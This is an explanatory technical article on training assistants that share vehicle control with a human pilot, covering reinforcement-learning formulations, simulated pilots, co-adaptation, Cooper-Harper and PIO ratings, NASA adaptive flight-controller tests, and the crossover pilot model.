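# Training controllers that share control with a person: simulated pilots and mutual adaptation

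## Sharing the controls with a learned system

In shared control, a person and a machine influence the same vehicle or device at the same time. Robotics papers usually call this shared autonomy. The person is the pilot, whether of an aircraft, a drone, a vehicle in a game or a robot arm, and the machine is the assistant, which many papers call the copilot. Engineers once wrote the assistant's rules by hand, but many now train it by trial and error. Training is difficult because an assistant that flies well alone can fly badly with a person, who reacts to it, makes human errors and changes with practice.

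### One step, from stick to motor

*Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) includes a task in which a pilot and a software assistant together land a real quadrotor on a small pad with its camera pointing at a particular object in the room. The pilot knows which object, but finds it hard to aim the camera and steer to the pad at once. The assistant receives the pad's position from a motion-capture system and has little trouble flying there, but its sensor readings don't identify the object.

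The pilot presses keys to select one of 18 actions. Each action combines one of six movements (left, right, forward, back, descend, hover) with a clockwise turn, a counter-clockwise turn or no turn. Suppose the pilot chooses "forward, turn clockwise". A neural network receives that choice along with ten numbers describing the drone's motion and its offset from the pad. The network outputs a value for each of the 18 actions, which estimates how well the rest of the flight will go if the drone takes that action now. A selection rule discards the actions whose values are too far below the highest, then picks the remaining action closest to the pilot's choice. If "forward, turn clockwise" has not been discarded, it is used unchanged. If the pad lies to the left, the rule may instead select "left, turn clockwise", which keeps the turn the pilot wanted. The drone's flight software converts the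 selected action into motor speeds, the camera picture shifts, and the pilot presses the next key.

A number α between 0 and 1 sets how far an action's value may fall below the best one. The assistant first subtracts the worst action's value from all the values, so that the worst action scores 0. An action is then eligible if it scores at least (1 − α) times the best score. With a best score of 10 and α = 0.6, any action scoring 4 or more is eligible. At α = 0 only the best action is eligible, so the assistant decides alone. At α = 1 every action is eligible, so the pilot's own is always used. Reddy and colleagues used only these two extremes on the real drone. The pilot's command went through whenever a key was down, and the assistant flew when the pilot let go.

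### Policies, rewards and learning

A policy is a rule, usually a neural network, that maps observations to an action. Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, where reward is a number that the designer attaches to what happens at each step. The standard mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. It consists of states $s$, actions $a$, a transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$ that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function $R$, and a discount factor $\gamma$, at most 1, which makes later reward count for less. Training looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected total

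$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\Big].$$

The values in the drone example estimate this total, starting from the current state and a given first action. Some algorithms learn such values and use them to choose actions. Others, including the widely used proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjust the policy directly to make actions that led to high reward more likely.

Either way, the learner needs a great many trials. Schaff and Walter (2020), in *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy*, trained their assistants for 100 million time steps. One of their test beds was Lunar Lander, a simple spacecraft-landing game that runs at 50 frames a second. A person acting as the pilot for that many steps would have to sit at the controls for 23 days without a break. Researchers therefore use a simulated pilot, a program that stands in for the person while the assistant is trained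 or tested.

Reward is hard to specify because only the pilot knows what counts as success. Reddy and colleagues split it into two parts. The general part covers things every pilot wants, so the designer can write it down in advance. On the drone, it penalized distance from the pad. The feedback part depends on the pilot's private aim and comes from outside the system. In the drone's case, an experimenter pressed a button at the end of the flight to record whether the camera faced the right object.

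### The problem written down

Let $s$ be the state of the vehicle and its surroundings, and $g$ the pilot's goal. At each step the following happens, in Schaff and Walter's version:

$$a_h \sim \pi_h(\cdot \mid s, g), \qquad a_r \sim \pi_r(\cdot \mid s, a_h), \qquad a = a_h + a_r, \qquad s' \sim T(\cdot \mid s, a).$$

The pilot draws an action $a_h$ from a policy $\pi_h$ that the assistant does not have. The assistant draws $a_r$ from its own policy $\pi_r$, the vehicle executes the sum, and the reward $R(s, a, g)$ depends on the goal $g$. The assistant's action is called a residual correction because it adjusts the pilot's command instead of replacing it. Addition suits continuous controls such as thrust, but separate key commands cannot be added, so Reddy and colleagues used a selection rule. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) describes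 a weighted blend of the pilot's command and an expert policy's command, where a learned policy sets the weight.

The hidden goal $g$ matters because the right action depends on it as well as on the state $s$. Suppose two pilots each have the drone in the same place at the same speed, but one wants the red chair in view and the other wants the door. The right action differs between them, so no policy that depends on $s$ alone can serve both. This makes the problem a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the full state is the pair $(s, g)$ but the assistant receives only $(s, a_h)$. *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (2026) sets up the problem in the same form for a robot arm.

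At any one step, then, the only fresh evidence about $g$ is what the pilot does. If the assistant had the pilot's policy and a list of possible goals, it could apply Bayes' rule:

$$P(g \mid s, a_h) \propto \pi_h(a_h \mid s, g)\, P(g).$$

This invented example applies the rule to a room with four objects, each equally likely to be the target at the start. One pilot turns clockwise 90% of the time when the target is the red chair and 30% of the time when it is another object. A single clockwise command from this pilot raises the probability that the red chair is the target from 25% to 50%. The same command from a pilot with rates of 50% and 40% raises it only to about 29%. The pilot's policy serves as a sensor in the POMDP, and some people's commands reveal the target more clearly than others'.

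Much of the literature assumes a known list of goals. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) still describes a fixed list as the common case, and offers a method that proposes new candidate goals as the work goes on. In most of their experiments, Reddy and colleagues used no list. They fed the pilot's raw action to the network, which had to learn what the action implied. Schaff and Walter dropped the goal from the assistant's problem. Their assistant minimizes the average size of its correction, $\mathbb{E}[\lVert a_r \rVert]$, while keeping the general reward above a threshold. Without the penalty on size, it could satisfy a rule against collisions by cancelling every command and holding the vehicle still. Because it has no goal, such an assistant can keep a pilot from crashing but cannot take over any steering toward the destination.

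### The pilot is part of the environment

From the assistant's side, the world after each action consists of a new vehicle state and a new command from the pilot. For a residual assistant the probability of that pair is

$$P(s', a_h' \mid s, a_h, a_r, g) = T(s' \mid s, a_h + a_r)\;\pi_h(a_h' \mid s', g).$$

The first factor describes the physics and the second describes the pilot. Replacing the pilot changes the second factor, so the assistant faces a different learning problem even though the drone is the same. The effect can be large. In Lunar Lander, Reddy and colleagues trained one assistant with a simulated pilot that only nudged the craft toward the landing site, ignoring gravity. That pair landed successfully in 46 of 100 attempts. An assistant trained with a slow-reacting expert never landed successfully when paired with the nudging pilot.

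This is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the situations in the training data and those met later. An evaluator can check for it with a cross-play test, which pairs the assistant with partners it did not train with and measures how the pair performs. The test is most needed after self-play, in which a policy trains with copies of itself, because new partners will not share its habits as the copies did.

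So far the equation treats the pilot's policy as fixed, but a real pilot's policy changes. Pilots steer by watching what their last input did, and Reddy and colleagues point out that an assistant that keeps ignoring the input removes this feedback and makes the input worse. Over longer use, pilots also learn what the assistant does and adapt their flying to it. So $\pi_h$ depends on $\pi_r$ and on the history the two have shared, and each improvement to the assistant can change how the pilot flies, after which it may no longer be an improvement. A simulated pilot with frozen settings doesn't capture this, because it responds to the drone's new position, as a person would, but its rule for responding never changes.

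Co-adaptation is the process in which pilot and assistant each change their behaviour in response to the other over repeated use. Researchers do not always use the term this way. In *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation*, Kumar, Chen and Wang (2024) found that authors used "co-adaptation" and "co-learning" interchangeably, and that about 6% of the applications they reviewed involved adaptation on only one side.

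### Two scales from flight testing

A pilot may land successfully as often with a poor assistant as with a good one, so counting successful landings is not enough to judge an assistant. Cooper and Harper (1969), in *The Use of Pilot Rating in the Evaluation of Aircraft Handling Qualities*, described the pilot as an adaptive controller who can get much the same performance out of very different aircraft by working harder. That extra effort leaves the pilot less attention for other tasks.

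Their remedy was to have the pilot rate the aircraft from 1 (best) to 10 (worst) for a stated task by answering up to three questions in order. The first is whether the aircraft is controllable. If not, the rating is 10. The second is whether the pilot can reach adequate performance with a tolerable workload. If not, the rating is 7, 8 or 9. The third is whether the aircraft is satisfactory without improvement. If not, the rating is 4, 5 or 6; if so, it is 1, 2 or 3. Within each range, the rating depends on compensation, the extra effort and attention with which a pilot makes up for an aircraft's faults.

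| Rating | Aircraft | Demand on the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Excellent | No compensation needed for desired performance |
| 2 | Good, negligible faults | No compensation needed for desired performance |
| 3 | Fair, mildly unpleasant | Minimal compensation for desired performance |
| 4 | Minor but annoying faults | Moderate compensation for desired performance |
| 5 | Moderately objectionable faults | Considerable compensation for adequate performance |
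| 6 | Very objectionable, still tolerable | Extensive compensation for adequate performance |
| 7 | Major faults | Adequate performance out of reach; control not in doubt |
| 8 | Major faults | Considerable compensation just to keep control |
| 9 | Major faults | Intense compensation just to keep control |
| 10 | Major faults | Loss of control at some point in the task |

The test team sets the limits for "desired" and "adequate" performance beforehand. *In-Flight Test Campaign to Validate PIO Detection and Assessment Tools* (Jones, Alexander and colleagues, 2020) counted a heading within 5 degrees as desired and within 10 as adequate for a precision hover in a helicopter. The same aircraft can earn a different rating if the limits change.

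The ratings only rank handling qualities. Nobody has shown that the step from 3 to 4 equals the step from 5 to 6, so an average of several pilots' ratings has no firm meaning, though engineers still compute such averages. Bailey, Jackson and colleagues (2009), in *Cooper-Harper Experience Report for Spacecraft Handling Qualities Applications*, call the rating a shorthand and regard the pilot's spoken comments as the more important result. They also group ratings 1 to 3 as Level 1, 4 to 6 as Level 2, and 7 to 9 as Level 3, a grouping that later reports use.

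A separate scale covers pilot-induced oscillation (PIO), an unwanted oscillation that the pilot's own corrections sustain through the aircraft and its control system. In the classic case, the aircraft's response is about 180 degrees, or half a cycle, out of phase with the pilot's input, according to guidance reproduced in the FAA Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee's *Topic 15 Pilot Induced Oscillations Recommendation Report* (2020). The nose rises and the pilot pushes, but by the time the push takes effect the nose is already falling, so the correction reinforces the oscillation. According to Jones and colleagues, PIO requires a pilot actively trying to control the aircraft, an unfavourable response from the vehicle, and an event that triggers the oscillation.

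The usual PIO scale runs from 1 to 6. A rating of 1 means no tendency toward unwanted motion. At 2, unwanted motions appear when the pilot flies abruptly or tries to hold tight control, but technique can suppress them. At 3, they appear easily, and the pilot can suppress them only by sacrificing performance or with considerable effort. At 4, the aircraft oscillates and the pilot has to ease off or abandon the task. At 5 and 6, the oscillations grow until the pilot releases or freezes the stick. Tight control or abrupt manoeuvres trigger them at 5, while ordinary flying can trigger them at 6.

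The same number means different things on the Cooper-Harper and PIO scales. In *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007) collected both ratings from pilots flying formation in a modified F-15 with a simulated jammed tail surface. In one flight, a pilot gave a 3 on each scale. The Cooper-Harper 3 rates the aircraft satisfactory, while the PIO 3 means that motions took real effort to suppress. Studies of learned assistants often use neither scale. Schaff and Walter counted successes and crashes and asked participants how much they agreed with statements such as "the assistant was trustworthy", so their results are hard to compare with those of an aircraft test.

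### The choices ahead

Someone training an assistant must first choose a simulated pilot, because that choice determines the environment the assistant learns in. The pilot may be a set of control equations, a near-optimal policy made worse by delay or random errors (a degraded expert), or a policy copied from recordings of people (behavioural cloning). The next choice is how much authority to give the assistant, which is set by the α of the selection rule, the permitted size of a correction, or the weight in a blend. An assistant with too little authority cannot prevent a crash, but too much also causes problems. People who flew Schaff and Walter's simulated drone commonly remarked that the assistant overrode them to keep the drone stable, and more flights ran out of time.

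An assistant trained with a single partner may be unprepared for anyone else, so the designer must also decide how many kinds of partner to include and how they should differ. The designer must then decide whether the assistant keeps learning once a real person is flying. Continued learning can fit the assistant to that person, but it may also change how the controls behave just as the person has got used to them. Finally, the designer must choose the pilots, tasks and ratings for testing the pair, and make the test long enough for the pilots to adapt.

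## What goes wrong when a pilot joins an adaptive controller

NASA has flown several controllers that keep changing their own settings in flight, with test pilots at the stick. They are meant to keep a damaged aircraft flyable. When the aircraft stops responding as its designers intended, the controller adjusts a few settings until the intended response returns. The pilot commands and the controller adds a correction, much as a residual assistant does. However, these controllers learned through adaptive-control laws, which are formulas that change each setting according to the current error, and not through reinforcement learning with a reward.

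### The NF-15B and the frozen tail surface

On NASA's NF-15B, the modified F-15 from the earlier rating example, the stick controlled the control surfaces only through computers. In the controller that Bosworth and Williams-Hayes describe, a reference model first turned the stick position into the rotation that an aircraft with good handling would make. A second stage used simplified aerodynamics to calculate the surface positions that would produce that rotation, and ordinary feedback corrected small mismatches. Three small neural networks, for pitch, roll and yaw, then added further corrections.

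Each network multiplied its inputs by weights and added up the products. The controller updated the weights 80 times a second. Leaving out a damping term, the change in a weight $w_i$ was

$$\Delta w_i = -G_i\, e\, b_i\, \Delta t,$$

where $e$ is the error signal for that axis, $b_i$ is the input that the weight multiplies, and $G_i$ sets the speed of learning. The update ran only when the error was larger than a threshold. Below it lay a dead zone, which kept the network from chasing small errors. To size the dead zones, the engineers flew moderately aggressive manoeuvres in a simulator, recorded the errors and set the thresholds at 120% of them.

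The failure being tested was a frozen left stabilator. The stabilators are the movable tail surfaces, and on this aircraft they supplied most of the pitch and roll control. With one of them fixed, a pitch command produced half the expected pitching moment and a strong rolling moment. Pulling the stick back rolled the aircraft faster than it pitched it. The engineers froze the surface at its trim position, the setting that holds the aircraft steady, and at 2 and 4 degrees away from trim. Once the aircraft had rebalanced itself, it responded to small stick movements in almost the same way in all three cases.

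Two test pilots flew formation behind another aircraft, first moving into position and then holding it. Each cell below gives the Cooper-Harper ratings for moving in and for holding position, followed by the PIO rating. Pilot B sometimes rated pitch and roll separately.

| Stabilator | Pilot | Adaptation off | Adaptation on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | A | 2, 2, 1 | – |
| Working | B | 3, 2, 2 | – |
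| Frozen at trim, first exposure | A | 6, 5, 4 | – |
| Frozen at trim, later date | A | 3, 3, 3 | 3, 3, "4 to 3" |
| Frozen at trim | B | 4, 4, 4 | 4; pitch 4, roll 7; pitch 2, roll 4 |
| Frozen at −2° | A | 2, 3, 2 | 2, 2, 1 |
| Frozen at −2° | B | 4, 3, 2 | 3; pitch 4, roll 7; pitch 2, roll 5 |
| Frozen at −4° | A | 3, 3, 2 | 3, 3, 2 |
| Frozen at −4° | B | 4, 3, 2 | 4; pitch 4, roll 4; pitch 2, roll 2 |

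The networks helped somewhat. With the surface frozen at −2 degrees, Pilot A gave the adapting aircraft the same ratings as the undamaged one and said it no longer felt sluggish. The flight data are consistent with this, as the peak of the pitch response moved from about 2.1 to nearly 3 radians per second. The unwanted roll from a pitch input also fell by about 30%.

Pilot B rated roll control a 7 in two of his three flights with adaptation, meaning that adequate performance was out of reach. He also reported roll oscillations, which he gave PIO ratings of 4 and 5. Pilot A had no comparable trouble. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes write that Pilot A had no PIO at all in these flights, which is hard to reconcile with the "4 to 3" in their own table. The evidence against the networks is stronger at −2 degrees than at trim. At −2 degrees, Pilot B's PIO rating went from 2 to 5 when adaptation came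 on, whereas at trim he had already given a 4 with it off.

### Two weights and a dead zone

Since the damaged aircraft behaved almost identically in all three cases, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes looked for the difference in what the networks had learned. They took the weights recorded at the end of each formation flight, held them constant in a linear model of the aircraft, and calculated how strongly the aircraft would roll in response to stick movements of different speeds. In Pilot B's two bad flights the response dropped away sharply above 4 to 5 radians per second, or somewhat less than one stick cycle per second. A normal aircraft has a gentler fall-off. (How such a response combines with a pilot's own delay to sustain an oscillation is a matter of stability arithmetic, which the pilot models of the next section supply.)

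Most of the odd response came from the fourth weight in the pitch network, WQ4, which fed roll motion into the pitch command. In Pilot B's −2 degree flight it had reached 0.33. When the engineers set it to zero in the model, the roll response looked conventional again, but the aircraft pitched more whenever the pilot moved the stick sideways. WQ4 had grown because it reduced that pitch error. It also made the roll response worse, but the pitch network's error signal didn't measure that.

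A weight in the roll network, WP1, which was −0.15 in the same flight, could have offset the harm. When the engineers moved it to its limit of −0.50 in the model and left WQ4 alone, the roll response returned to what the designers wanted, with no apparent drawback. Something like this seems to have happened in Pilot B's −4 degree flight, where WQ4 was also high but WP1 offset it. Pilot B reported no oscillation.

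WP1 stayed put at −2 degrees because the roll errors from formation flying all fell inside the dead zone, so they entered the learning formula as zero. The roll weights moved when the failure began and then hardly changed. This kind of formation flying calls mostly for pitch corrections, and even the roll oscillation, which was bad enough for a test pilot to rate it 7, produced only errors within the dead zone.

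Bosworth and Williams-Hayes recommend smaller dead zones, balanced against the risk of a controller that reacts to everything. Their explanation fits the flight data well, but they support the repair only with a calculation that used frozen weights, and they report no flight test of it. The origin of the fault is less in doubt. It is a case of distribution shift, because the thresholds were set from simulated manoeuvres whose errors were larger than the roll errors of a real pilot holding station behind another aircraft.

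### The pilots were adapting too

Pilot A first encountered the frozen stabilator early in the programme, with adaptation off, and reported a "real huge PIO tendency". The ratings were 6, 5 and 4. The tests were interrupted before the crew could switch on the networks. When Pilot A tested the same failure on a later date, again without adaptation, the ratings were 3, 3 and 3. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes attributed the change to familiarity.

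With adaptation on, Pilot A's Cooper-Harper ratings for this failure were 3 and 3, the same as on that second unassisted flight. If the only comparison had been with the first exposure, the networks would have wrongly appeared to improve the ratings greatly. First exposures go badly in other aircraft too. According to the National Academies, 7 of the 15 oscillation incidents in the 1960 tests of the Saab J-35 happened when a pilot was flying the type for the first time.

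The pilots' adjustments also changed the data the networks learned from. To correct pitch, a pilot would unconsciously push the stick diagonally, cancelling the unwanted roll by hand. Suppose a pilot always adds one centimetre of sideways stick to every two centimetres of pull. Pitch rate and roll rate then tend to rise and fall together, so a network can cancel the same error with a weight on either one or with many mixtures of the two. A mixture that works for the diagonal movement may be wrong when the pilot moves the stick straight sideways. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes say only that diagonal inputs could affect the weights. They don't show that this caused Pilot B's oscillation, but it is a plausible reason why two competent pilots could end up with aircraft that behave differently after the same failure.

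### Three simpler controllers on an F/A-18

NASA deliberately made its next adaptive controllers simpler. Miller (2014) reports in *Full Scale Advanced Systems Testbed (FAST)* that ten research flights in 2011 on a modified F/A-18 exposed several kinds of adverse interaction between pilot and controller. Hanson, Schaefer and colleagues give the details in *Handling Qualities Evaluations of Low Complexity Model Reference Adaptive Controllers*.

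The basic controller, sMRAC, had in effect one adjustable number for pitch and one for roll. In roll, with the constants folded into the learning rate $\Gamma$, its rule was

$$\dot{\hat\theta}_p = \Gamma\,(p_m - p)\,p,$$

where $p$ is the aircraft's roll rate, $p_m$ is the roll rate of the reference model, and the controller adds the correction $\hat\theta_p\, p$ to the command. If the aircraft has lost some of its natural resistance to rolling, $\hat\theta_p$ should settle at the value that replaces it.

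In the simulator, this rule over-adapted when the pilot gave rapid commands. The aircraft lagged behind the reference model, and no value of $\hat\theta_p$ could remove the resulting error, so $\hat\theta_p$ kept growing. Eventually the controller commanded faster movement than the control surfaces could deliver, and the aircraft became unstable. The same thing happened with failures that the adjustable numbers did not represent.

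To curb this, the engineers built a second controller, onMRAC, that learned more slowly during large motions and damped swings in its adjustable parameters. A third, onMRAC+, also had a separate correction in each axis to counter disturbances such as gusts. The engineers tuned all three with aggressive inputs in the piloted simulator, seeking the fastest adaptation without side effects.

In the flights that Hanson and colleagues describe, the simplest of the three controllers behaved best and had no significant side effects. The other two had problems that no one had expected from the simulator tests.

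On an undamaged aircraft, onMRAC+ degraded the handling. In these tests, Pilot A rated the controller a Cooper-Harper 5 for swinging onto a target in a 2 g turn, with a PIO rating of 3. The disturbance correction had begun to oscillate. Because it acted directly on the pitch command, the same stick movement produced a different response from one moment to the next. The pilot responded with sharper inputs, and a minor oscillation followed. The designers had switched off the damping on this correction in pitch for the experiment. Turning the damping on prevented the interaction in simulation.

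onMRAC produced the most serious event, a severe roll oscillation during formation flight with a simulated loss of roll damping. At first $\hat\theta_p$ was at the right value to cancel the failure. Then the vortex from the lead aircraft's wingtip pushed steadily on one side of the test aircraft, leaving a constant error in roll. With a constant error in the formula, $\hat\theta_p$ rises when the aircraft rolls one way and falls when it rolls the other. It was now following the pilot's manoeuvring instead of estimating the missing damping. One roll drove it to zero, which brought the failure back. About two seconds later another roll drove it to the opposite of the correct value, which roughly doubled the failure, and the oscillation began.

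A pilot's habits can cause the same constant error. In another task, Pilot A regularly held rudder against the stick, which left a steady roll error even though there was no vortex. The roll setting drifted again, and the aircraft traced a figure of eight around its target. Hanson and colleagues propose a filter that removes the steady part of the roll signals before they reach the learning rule. A similar filter had already worked in the pitch axis.

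In *Handling Qualities of Model Reference Adaptive Controllers with Varying Complexity*, Schaefer, Hanson and colleagues flew the F/A-18 with its left stabilator frozen, a failure similar to the NF-15B's. Learning was slowed during large motions to prevent over-adaptation, but it sped up again whenever the pilot's input passed near zero, so the pitch setting moved in sharp jumps and never settled. One pilot rated the basic controller a 3 and onMRAC a 4, blaming the extra work in pitch for the worse rating. The other pilot gave every version the same rating.

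Adaptation still helped in some cases. In the two damping failures, all three controllers improved the ratings for moving into position. When Schaefer and colleagues made sideways stick movements disturb the pitch axis, three pilots rated onMRAC+ as highly for holding position as they had rated the undamaged aircraft. Problems arose with particular combinations of controller, task and pilot, and these could not be reliably identified from the usual engineering measure, tracking error, which is the accumulated difference between the aircraft and its reference model. With reduced pitch damping, onMRAC brought Pilot A's tracking error in the turning task down to the level of the undamaged aircraft, yet the pilot gave it a worse rating of 5 instead of 2. With reduced roll damping, the adaptive controller with the worst rating had the lowest tracking error for moving into position. The pilot had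 flown it more gently, possibly because of the severe oscillation on an earlier attempt.

### When quick stick movements look like vibration

In late 2013 the same F/A-18 carried a prototype of the flight software for NASA's Space Launch System rocket. Hanson, Miller and colleagues made the aircraft respond in pitch as the rocket would, and had two pilots steer 25 trajectories by hand, some with adaptation and some without (*Launch Vehicle Manual Steering with Adaptive Augmenting Control*).

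The rocket's adaptive law changes a single gain, between 0.5 and 2, that multiplies the controller's output. Poor tracking raises the gain. Strong activity in the frequency band of structural bending and sloshing fuel lowers it, on the assumption that too much gain is exciting the vibration. An autopilot doesn't normally make commands in that band, but a pilot in a hurry does. The vibration filter picked up the pilot's brisk inputs, and the gain fell. This made the vehicle less responsive, so the pilot moved the stick harder, and the gain fell further.

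When two steering failures were spaced apart in the flight, adaptation reduced the autopilot's tracking error but increased the pilots' error. In a harder case that added wind shear, the gain swung between its two limits while Pilot A fought an oscillation rated 5 on the PIO scale. On the next attempt, Pilot A stopped trying for tight control. The swings disappeared, the tracking error fell, and the rating dropped to 4.

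The pilot and the adaptive controller worked well together when lowering the gain was the right response. In a case with sloshing fuel, Pilot B completed the trajectory with adaptation, but without it he set off an instability that exceeded the load limit after about 48 seconds.

Hanson and colleagues advise against combining this adaptive law with manual steering until someone redesigns one or the other. They don't think pilots can be relied on to fly more gently, because a crew would probably steer by hand only after a failure, when people naturally push harder. They suggest filtering the pilot's commands or using a stick that stiffens under rapid inputs. *Flight Test Evaluation of a Loss of Control Mitigation System* describes a similar device, which adjusts the gain on the pilot's commands to suppress oscillation and applies a force to the stick so the pilot knows it is active.

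### How quickly should the controller adapt?

Experiments at NASA suggest that pilots do better when an adaptive controller adapts quickly, even though a slower change might seem easier to follow. Trujillo and Gregory (2013), in *Adaptive Controller Adaptation Time and Available Control Authority Effects on Piloting*, varied how long the controller took to restore normal behaviour after the dynamics changed. An adaptation time of three seconds helped pilots most, as measured by their flight-path errors and their ratings of controllability. Workload also fell with the adaptive controller. Altitude errors and mental demand both rose when pilots had a display showing how much of the safe flight envelope a manoeuvre was using.

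*Adaptive Controller Effects on Pilot Behavior* reports a related experiment with failed control surfaces. Pitch and roll errors grew with adaptation time, and so did the pilots' stick inputs, particularly while the controller was still adapting. The paper recommends that the controller adapt as fast as possible.

In an earlier experiment, *Piloting Changes to Changing Aircraft Dynamics*, Trujillo and Gregory tested how sensitive pilots are to the aircraft's response. Four pilots each flew 35 short pitch-tracking runs in a simulator with no adaptive controller, and the aircraft's behaviour changed only between runs. The average error was 1.85 degrees with no added delay, 1.70 degrees with 75 milliseconds and 2.28 degrees with 150 milliseconds. Slowing the aircraft's natural pitch response from 1 Hz to 0.5 Hz raised the error from 1.70 to 2.46 degrees. Pilots called runs "PIO prone" (prone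 to pilot-induced oscillation) 13 times, always with the slowest-responding aircraft, and 10 of those runs had the longest delay. Differences between the pilots mattered more than any aircraft setting, and the pilot with the fewest flying hours had the largest errors.

These results support fast adaptation only when the controller settles on the right values. Trujillo and Gregory defined adaptation time as the time to recover the normal aircraft's behavior. In a typical run, the NF-15B's weights settled within about ten seconds of the pilot's more aggressive flying, but in Pilot B's case they settled on values that spoiled the roll response. On the F/A-18, onMRAC moved away from a correct setting within seconds, and a faster learning rate would have made that worse. It makes sense to first establish where the controller settles with several pilots, in tasks that include steady offsets and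 abrupt inputs, and then make it adapt as fast as those tests allow.

### What carries over to a learned assistant

Most assistants trained by reinforcement learning learn before flight and then keep their network weights fixed. They cannot repeat the F/A-18's roll event in the same form, because they have no setting that a wingtip vortex could drive to the wrong value in two seconds. An assistant that keeps learning during use is much closer to these adaptive controllers. The repairs don't transfer directly, since a filter or damping term designed for a one-line update rule has no obvious place in a policy with thousands of weights. Diagnosis will also be harder. The NASA engineers could identify the weight that carried roll motion into pitch, set it to zero and recalculate the response, but a large network rarely has a single weight with so clear a role.

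The dependence on the pilot carries over to any learner whose data include a person's commands. Such a learner can fit the person's habits as if they were properties of the vehicle, and it can reduce its own error while making the vehicle harder to fly. A penalty that ignores small errors, or a reward that leaves out oscillation, can make the learner insensitive to the same kind of problem as the NF-15B's dead zones did. Each test involved only two to four pilots, too few to estimate how often such failures occur.

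In nearly all of these cases, it would have helped to inspect the stick record as well as the vehicle's path. *Complexity and Pilot Workload Metrics for the Evaluation of Adaptive Flight Controls* (Hanson, Schaefer and colleagues, 2014) presents two measures for doing this, along with a rating scale for side effects that are merely annoying. In the rocket tests, the first measure, aggressiveness, was the average size of the pilot's commands after removing any steady part, as a share of the allowed range. The second, duty cycle, was the number of significant reversals the pilot made per second. Schaefer and colleagues also plotted pitch stick against roll stick, which shows a habit of moving the stick diagonally as a sloping line.

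| Symptom | Likely cause | Record to inspect |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot reports an oscillation, but the controller's settings for that axis stay still | The dead zone is wider than the errors in the oscillation | Error before and after the dead zone, with the weights |
| Pilots give very different ratings after the same failure | Their inputs led the controller to different settings | Final settings from each flight; pitch stick plotted against roll stick |
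| Control surfaces reach their maximum speed during rapid inputs | Over-adaptation to an error that the settings cannot remove | Surface speeds; settings that grow while the error persists |
| Handling worsens suddenly during a steady offset | A constant error makes the settings follow the pilot's manoeuvres | Error, rotation rate and settings on one time axis |
| The vehicle responds less as the pilot works harder | The controller treats pilot inputs as vibration | Gain and stick input, compared with an autopilot run of the same case |
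| The response to small inputs is jumpy | Learning speeds up when inputs pass near zero | Settings plotted against stick position |
| Tracking error is low but the rating is poor | The pilot is compensating, or has stopped attempting tight control | Aggressiveness, duty cycle and the pilot's comments |
| Ratings improve although the controller has not changed | The pilot has learned the failure | Order and dates of flights; repeat flights with adaptation off |

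## Modelling the pilot with control equations

The oldest way to build a simulated pilot is to write equations for what a person does with the stick and fit the constants to recorded flying. Most of these equations come from tracking experiments, in which a person uses a stick to keep a marker on a target that moves up and down a screen. The target's path is a sum of sine waves, too irregular to predict, so the person has to keep correcting the error.

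### The crossover model

Let $r$ be the target, $y$ the vehicle's response and $e = r - y$ the error. The pilot turns the error into a stick movement, and the vehicle turns the stick movement into a response. Engineers describe each step with a transfer function, which gives the change in size and the lag of a sine wave of any frequency $\omega$ as it passes through. The frequency enters through the symbol $s = j\omega$, where $j$ is the square root of −1. With $Y_h$ for the pilot and $Y_p$ for the vehicle,

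$$y = Y_h Y_p\, e, \qquad\text{so}\qquad e = \frac{r}{1 + Y_h Y_p}.$$

A large product $Y_h Y_p$ keeps the error small, but the product can't stay large at every frequency because a person takes time to react. Corrections to a fast movement arrive late, and a correction that arrives half a cycle late pushes the wrong way. For the pair to be stable, the product's magnitude must fall below 1 before the total lag reaches 180 degrees. The crossover frequency, $\omega_c$, is the frequency at which the magnitude equals 1.

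How steeply the product falls also matters. A product proportional to $1/s$ halves each time the frequency doubles, and it costs 90 degrees of lag. A product proportional to $1/s^2$ falls faster but costs 180 degrees, which leaves no room for a reaction time. A good controller therefore makes the product fall like $1/s$ around crossover. The engineer Duane McRuer and colleagues found in tracking experiments that people do this too. Their crossover model is

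$$Y_h(s)\,Y_p(s) \approx \frac{\omega_c\, e^{-\tau s}}{s} \qquad \text{near } \omega_c,$$

where $\tau$ is the effective delay, made up of reaction time and the lag of the muscles.

The equation describes the pilot and vehicle together, so the pilot's part depends on the vehicle. If the vehicle is $K/s$, the pilot only has to multiply the error by a constant $K_h$, which gives $\omega_c = K K_h$. With other vehicles, the pilot has to do more than this. In *A Control Theoretical Adaptive Human Pilot Model*, Tohidi and Yildiz (2020) fitted curves to the classic measurements of crossover frequency. The last column below applies their curves to a target whose fastest component is 1.5 radians per second.

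| Vehicle | A steady stick produces | The pilot has to add | $\omega_c$ (rad/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $K$ | a steady position | lag: smooth the error before acting | 5.1 |
| $K/s$ | a steady rate | only a constant gain | 4.5 |
| $K/s^2$ | a steady acceleration | lead: act on how fast the error is changing | 3.2 |

The model implies that pilots can adapt to some changes made by an assistant much more easily than others. If the assistant makes the vehicle twice as sensitive, the pilot halves the stick movements and $\omega_c$ stays the same. If the assistant adds delay, the pilot can offset only part of it by anticipating. This takes effort, which a Cooper-Harper rating records as part of the pilot's compensation.

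### What a tenth of a second costs

The phase margin is the lag still available at crossover before the total reaches 180 degrees. In the crossover model the $1/s$ uses 90 degrees and the delay uses $\omega_c \tau$ radians, so

$$\phi_m = 90^\circ - 57.3^\circ\, \omega_c \tau.$$

A pilot with $\omega_c = 4$ rad/s and $\tau = 0.25$ s has $\omega_c\tau = 1$ and a phase margin of about 33 degrees. If an assistant delays the pilot's commands by 0.1 seconds, the product rises to 1.4 and the margin drops to about 10 degrees. To restore the original margin, the pilot must lower $\omega_c$ to about 2.9 rad/s, so that $\omega_c \times 0.35$ is 1 again.

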